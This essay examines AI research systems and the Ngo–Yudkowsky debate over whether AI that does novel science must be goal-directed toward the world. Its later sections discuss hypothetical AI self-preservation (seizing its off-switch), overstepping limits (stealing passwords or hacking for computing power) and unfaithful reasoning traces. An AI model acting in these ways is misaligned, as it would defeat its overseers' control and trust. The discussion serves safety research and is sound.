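SciMuse is an AI system that suggests research ideas. Its makers asked 110 research group leaders to rate 4,400 suggestions, and nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. It would help to know how often the same people would rate a colleague's idea that highly. The ratings also don't measure whether the ideas would succeed.

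Another is Google's AI co-scientist, whose agents generate hypotheses to answer a scientist's question, review them and make them compete, then present the best. A group at Imperial College London asked it about the transfer of genes between bacteria, and its top hypothesis matched a mechanism the group had confirmed but not yet published. This is impressive, but the group already knew the question was worth asking. The co-scientist chose among answers, as AlphaEvolve chooses among programs, but it used a language model's evaluations instead of a measured score.

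Other systems learn from published papers to predict what scientists will work on next. Khosrowi points out that published papers are a filtered sample because they leave out ideas that researchers considered and dropped. A system that predicts the most likely topics may also recommend what people would have done anyway. Khosrowi describes one system, by Sourati and Evans, that records who has worked on what and with whom, so it can also suggest promising hypotheses that nobody is well placed to think of. Khosrowi also worries that these predictions can influence the research they predict. If a funder backs a topic because a system predicted that it would grow, the topic will probably grow, and the prediction will look accurate whether or not the topic was worth funding.

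OpenAI's release may include problems that no person chose. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

OpenAI chose the Navier–Stokes problem for an unusual reason. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model to work on the million-dollar problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. The rumour was useful because it suggested that an AI system could solve at least one of these problems. The astronomers who worked on Mercury's orbit had no comparable sign that their problem could be solved.

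| | Who held the goal? | How many steps ahead? | What changed the plan? | What supplied the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | The person who wrote the scoring program | One edit | The scores | An edit that nobody could pick out before testing |
| AI co-scientist, 2025 | The scientists who asked | One set of hypotheses | Review and competition among them | A proposed hypothesis, which people had to test |
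| Astra on Erdős's problems, 2026 | Bloom | Unknown, though transcripts may show it | Probably arguments that failed | Derivation |
| OpenAI's October release, 2026 | OpenAI, and possibly the model | Unknown | Unknown | Derivation, but the source of the ideas is often unclear |

### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders don't know what a model learned from. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Using problems that are really open, as Bloom did, rules out that mistake but not help from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. Buckmaster also said that mathematicians who use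 AI models may be giving them information without realizing it, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. A full training record would also show how much of a model's intuition came from practice at reaching set goals, a question researchers have not settled for human experts either.

Discarded attempts are also mostly invisible. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the computing needed to find ten solutions published in August cost about $2,000. Epoch spent over a hundred times as much to solve five problems with a version of the same model. Epoch's total includes every failure and the work of writing proofs in Lean, while OpenAI's may include only the successful searches. Epoch's problems may also have been harder. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the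 problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

Even a complete transcript of a model's reasoning might mislead. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, one model's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and another's 39%. Newer models may do better, but a written plan could still be partly a tidied account, like those scientists give of their own work. OpenAI has released only abridged summaries of the reasoning behind ten of its 372 families of results.

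Someone with access to the model could test whether its written plans matter by deleting a subgoal from its reasoning partway through a proof and checking whether the search changes direction when the model continues. Repeating this on the problems that Astra solves every time would show how much those solutions depend on the plan.

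## Does human discovery tell us what AI science requires?

AI companies disclose little about how their models search, so people trying to predict what future AI scientists will be like often reason from human scientists instead. Ngo and Yudkowsky did this in late 2021, in a written exchange about whether an AI system could do difficult science, such as inventing nanotechnology, by *shallow* thinking, which recombines learned patterns. Their usual example of a shallow thinker was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When asked what deeper thinking involves, Yudkowsky mentioned discarding the generalizations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask.

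Ngo described two pictures of discovery. In one, a scientist has to be very goal-directed in choosing and testing hypotheses. In the other, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' real-world consequences. Yudkowsky replied that the first is true and the second is false. He gave the example of a watch. Someone who can't see inside it might think the minute hand and the second hand move for unrelated reasons, but one battery and one timing mechanism drive both. Likewise, he said, flashes of insight come to people who were looking in "nonrandom places". If they weren't following a plan, they were following "an intuition trained by past success and failure", much as a person can walk without planning because she learned as a baby by falling over.

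Ngo agreed that the first picture is probably truer of human scientists, but he suspected that this might be because evolution has hardly optimized people for science. It has optimized them heavily for physical activity, where the second picture may fit better. A coach can tell a player what to practise, but almost all of the player's improvement comes from training her intuitions through practice.

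Yudkowsky had already conceded that he could not absolutely rule out a system that does science well by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He thought this very unlikely, but called it "an imaginable surprise". AI had surprised people in this way before. In 2014, he said, hardly anyone would have guessed that the board game Go needed shallower thinking than driving a car.

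### The argument in four steps

Neither man set out the argument from human science to AI in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Human discoverers choose what to think about and what to try by where they expect it to lead.
2. When they rely on intuition instead, they got that intuition from earlier goal-directed effort.
3. Any system that makes equally difficult discoveries has to work in the same way.
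4. A system that chooses its thoughts for their expected results will also choose its actions in the world for their expected results.

If all four are true, an AI system that can do new science will also be good at bringing about outcomes in the world, including ones its makers don't want. People in this debate call the kind of thinking involved *consequentialist cognition*, which selects actions or thoughts by their expected effect on an outcome. This is different from consequentialism, the ethical theory.

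The first premise is true of most discoverers if it requires looking only a step or two ahead. Krebs chose each week's experiments for what they might reveal about urea, and Wiles dropped one method for another that looked more promising. Long plans are rare outside mathematics and well-specified engineering, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Someone who chooses each thought because it looks promising is already selecting by consequences, even if she can't see more than a few hours ahead.

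Famous successes can at least show whether discovery requires planning, because a single discovery made without any would show that it doesn't. The discovery of X-rays comes close, since Röntgen had no reason to expect his screen to glow. But for both X-rays and penicillin, only the first observation was accidental, and much of the rest came from planned work.

Yudkowsky's own historical example is weaker than these. Ngo suggested that the early builders of engines hadn't relied much on deep principles, and Yudkowsky answered that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. But Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Yudkowsky is partly right about the better engines, since James Watt measured quantities of heat before he improved on Newcomen's design.

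The second premise goes beyond the evidence. Sweller's students tended to learn more without a specific goal, which suggests that people can build up intuition in other ways. Yudkowsky's baby is an awkward example for the same reason. She learns to walk by trying things, falling over, and keeping what works, which is closer to Campbell's blind variation than to planning.

Campbell's defenders trace every informed guess to earlier blind trials, while Yudkowsky traces every good hunch to earlier striving. The same hunch could have both histories, and it is hard to think of one that would refute either account. But both sides agree that something selected the ways of thinking that worked. That claim is weaker than the second premise and much better supported.

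The difference matters for AI because engineers can build the two kinds of selection separately. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a reward when it does well and becomes more likely to repeat what it did. A *model-based* system predicts where its options lead and compares them, while a *model-free* system learns what has led to reward in similar situations. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) discusses a language model that learned to write long passages of reasoning through model-free training on mathematics problems. The passages resemble human thoughts, but they emerged only because they helped the model get the reward. So a system could be very good at choosing which thought to write next without predicting, at that moment, where the thought will lead.

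### Could another kind of mind do it differently?

Human science provides the least evidence about the third premise, because it involves only one species. Even if every human discoverer had directed their thinking toward a goal, another kind of mind might make discoveries without doing so.

But people change their methods with training. In Larkin's physics problems, novices used means-ends analysis, working backward from the unknown quantity, while experts worked forward from the given ones. If Ngo is right that evolution has barely prepared people for science, human scientists may all be something like novices, and a system with enough training in science could be the first expert. However, experts return to means-ends analysis when a problem is unfamiliar, and research problems usually are.

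Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues that we should expect any system that invents concepts to steer its thoughts. He compares understanding a new field to winning a video game in which the moves are thoughts, such as asking whether two ideas are analogous or whether a pattern holds more generally. Each move affects which moves come next, and the player often finds out only later whether a move was wise. Byrnes concludes that the system has to try many thoughts and learn from experience which kinds work, so it needs reinforcement learning with thoughts as the moves.

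In Byrnes's example, an AI system developing concepts to help someone invent a microscope notices that lenses may be related to a certain branch of geometry. It should then make understanding that geometry a temporary goal and reread a textbook because it expects to understand more afterwards. It should also learn whether such detours tend to be worthwhile. He thinks that a system with these abilities would, by default, work out that controlling its own off-switch would help it keep learning.

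The first part of his argument is convincing. Dunbar's genetics students all had the same experiments to choose from, and their success depended largely on which question they chose to pursue. But the argument shows only that something has to select thoughts by their results, and this need not be the thinker. In AlphaEvolve, the language model can propose edits without looking ahead, because a separate program scores them and the system keeps the good ones.

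Language models may also get much of their ability without pursuing anything. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (tailcalled, 2023) distinguishes abilities that a system gets by copying what people have written from abilities that it gets by pursuing consequences. Byrnes takes this up in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), with a partly made-up example of a model's chances of producing a difficult proof at each stage of its training:

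| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict human text | 0.1% |
| After training on people's or AI systems' preferences | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Learning to predict text raises the chance by 47 powers of ten, and all the later training raises it by about two and a half more. By that measure, this imitation supplies about 95% of the improvement, though Byrnes puts the share at 99%. He expects it to shrink if companies do much more reinforcement learning.

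The same invented numbers show how Yudkowsky's shallow scientist might work. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would find a proof about 95% of the time if it made 3,000 attempts and a program checked each one. Nobody would have trained the model to pursue proofs, but its success would still depend heavily on human planning, because many of the people whose writing it learned from had planned their work.

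Steven Byrnes doubts that imitation can go far beyond what people already know. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast Doom Debates about the AI takeoff he considers most likely, he said that language models struggle more the further they get from what humans have already done. Mathematicians could test this on the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 by working out how far each departs from known methods. Even if many of the proofs are very original, the cause might be reinforcement learning, which would support Byrnes's view that inventing concepts requires it.

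Those proofs do not settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky either. In 2021 Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", and Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He also said that if a system trained on scientific papers began to produce credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, its training had probably taken it past the point of safe shallowness. On that view a scientific success is a sign of deep thinking, so researchers could not prove him wrong by listing successes and would have to examine how the system reached them.

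### Steering thoughts and steering the world

The meaning of "goal-directed" changes between the third premise and the fourth. In the first three, the goal is an answer, and a discoverer chooses the thoughts and experiments that might lead to it. In the fourth, the goal is a state of the world, and a system chooses any action that would bring it about. A mathematician who tries a lemma because it may lead to a proof is goal-directed in the first sense. She would also be goal-directed in the second sense if she broke into a rival's office to read his notes.

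In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two writers on AI safety, one of them, Matt, asks whether there could be a "research-project-executing machine" that does not try to push the world into a certain state by every available means. Such a system might know how to hack into a server to get more computing power but "not see any reason to". He suggests that a model could learn to combine human research habits effectively without searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goal. He sees how much a system knows as separate from how much of that knowledge it uses to plan.

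The other speaker thinks they are separate only in less capable systems. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some piece of knowledge, find it, and use it to plan further. A system that had learned to do this in thousands of situations would probably do it in nearly all of them. The speaker also claims that any really novel six-month project has more than ten parts that are less like the system's training than finding extra processors would be, even if that meant asking people for access or stealing passwords. Matt says he has no refutation. Yudkowsky made a similar point by asking why a system able to invent nanotechnology would not also notice "that the world contains humans".

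Human discoverers provide examples for both sides. When Edison needed cheap platinum for his lamps, he wrote to mining districts and American ambassadors to find it, which is the pattern the second speaker describes. Wiles worked on Fermat's theorem for seven years and needed little besides other people's papers. As far as anyone knows, neither of them stole anything, but people have other motives and can go to prison, so their restraint is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave.

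Human skill also transfers poorly between fields. Chess masters had no advantage in remembering randomly placed pieces, so someone who is very good at choosing thoughts in one field may be ordinary in another. An AI system trained on everything from geometry to network security may be less specialized. The fourth premise therefore seems plausible for a system that has to obtain its own materials and information over months, but it is much weaker for one that receives a conjecture, proves it and stops.

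A system might also start with limited goals and lose the limits. The second speaker in the dialogue thinks goals that vary with context are unstable, because the system will change them when it reflects on them. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* partly agrees with a related "internal competition" argument, that a mind with mixed motives will come to care only about future outcomes. But the commenter doubts that Yudkowsky ever claimed all of an advanced AI's preferences would be about the future. The history of science can't help much here because, although scientists keep mixed motives all their lives, they can't rewrite their own minds.

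### A scientist without goals

If steering thoughts and steering the world are separable, someone might be able to build a system that does only the first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called *Scientist AI*. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty.

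Bengio and his co-authors argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency, because it can turn its probabilities into experimental designs. One standard way is to choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. With Dunbar and Klahr's toy tank, for example, the system would recommend a program for which rival theories of the "repeat" key predict different movements, since the result would rule out at least one of them.

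This calculation does choose an action for its expected effect, but the effect is on somebody's knowledge. The system does the calculation only because a person asked, and the person decides whether to run the experiment. Bengio and colleagues would also train the system toward an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, so that influencing events wouldn't help it meet that objective. They can accept that discovery takes a kind of search and still deny that the system doing the search needs goals about the world.

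Byrnes's argument challenges this design. The number of possible theories is enormous, and if the only way to find good ones is to learn which thoughts to think, the world model would need the same learned search that makes him worry about the off-switch. Defenders of the proposal could reply that the right answer to a question about the data stays the same whatever the system does, so power wouldn't help the search. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether it would hold for a very capable search, and the paper presents only a research plan, without a working system.

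Simon's BACON program is a small precedent for a Scientist AI that relies on people to frame its questions. BACON's only goal was to find a column of constant values, but people had to choose its data. Such a Scientist AI might be safe and useful but leave people with the hardest part of discovery.

### Plans that nobody holds

The first premise may also be true of communities without being true of their members. Aschbacher could prove theorems that completed parts of the classification of the finite simple groups without planning the classification himself, because Gorenstein had supplied the plan. At the immunology meeting that Dunbar recorded, several people built the new explanation together. If a plan can be spread over many people, an AI system could do the work of any one of them without holding the plan. In 2021, Ngo expected something like this, with people finding increasingly clever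 ways to make narrow systems do more of the work.

The reply is that this only works while people supply the rest. A system that replaced the whole community would have to do whatever the community did, including choosing the problems and noticing the mistakes. Byrnes holds AI to this standard. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he stresses that human societies invented language, science and technology from scratch, and expects future AI systems to be able to do the same.

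But a system could perhaps contain a community without one planner directing it. In the discussion below the interview with Byrnes, a commenter imagined a million copies of a model that each work for a week, with the next model learning from all their experience, as each generation of people learns from the last. No copy would need a plan longer than a week. Byrnes answered that the models would learn from their own mistakes as if they were correct and gradually get worse. Another commenter thought this might not happen if the copies ran experiments, had people review the results, and trained only on finished work.

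The history of science supports the second commenter. Nearly half of the surprising results that Fugelsang and colleagues' biologists checked did not recur, so a laboratory that taught its students every surprise would have taught them many errors. Human communities catch many of these errors by repeating experiments and criticizing one another, which they can do without a central director. But they also have people like Gorenstein and the managers of the Manhattan Project, who choose what others should work on based on where it will lead. A system that replaced those people would need a planner to do their job.

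Some research is harder to divide up than Gorenstein's programme was. Byrnes says that when he worked on a team inventing new devices, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and only someone who understood both the laser and the algorithm, and knew what the device was for, could see that. Similarly, the Wright brothers designed their propeller from their theory of wings.

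### Four differences between AI and human scientists

AI systems can make far more attempts than people can, which can replace planning on short problems and make good subgoals more valuable on long ones. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a model has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each step right. If it can check only the finished proof, it will need about 10 billion attempts at the whole proof. If it can check each step before taking the next, it will need only about 100 attempts at single steps. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads toward the theorem. Somebody or something has to judge that, and judging it well is much of what a planner does.

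The breadth of a model's reading also has two opposing implications. Chain came across Fleming's paper while reading for a survey, and Deligne found what he needed in a 1939 method for a different problem. A model trained on most of the published literature might recognize such connections at once, without a lucky encounter or a long search. This weakens the third premise. But the same reading includes a great deal about computers, money and people, so a broadly trained system would have more of the knowledge needed to act in the world than a mathematician who has read only mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3's breadth didn't amount to much without depth.

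In mathematics, a computer can often check a finished proof quickly and reliably, so a system can succeed by trial and error. This again weakens the third premise. But companies can also train models by rewarding correct proofs, the kind of training Byrnes fears most. He thinks it selects for succeeding by any means necessary, and he cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. A system could therefore need less planning to solve each problem but have had much more training in pursuing goals.

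Outside mathematics, many experiments are slow and expensive for AI systems as well as people. If one idea in a thousand works and each test takes a week, testing ideas one at a time will take about 19 years on average. Ngo suggested training a second AI system to make up for missing simulations, and Yudkowsky objected that if there are too few real examples to train the first system, there are too few to train the second. Such a system has to choose its experiments well, so the way biologists plan is a better guide to what it would need than the way AI systems solve mathematical problems. If it also ran its own laboratory, it would have to order supplies, book equipment and perhaps persuade people to help, so it would be planning actions in the world as well as directing its own thinking.
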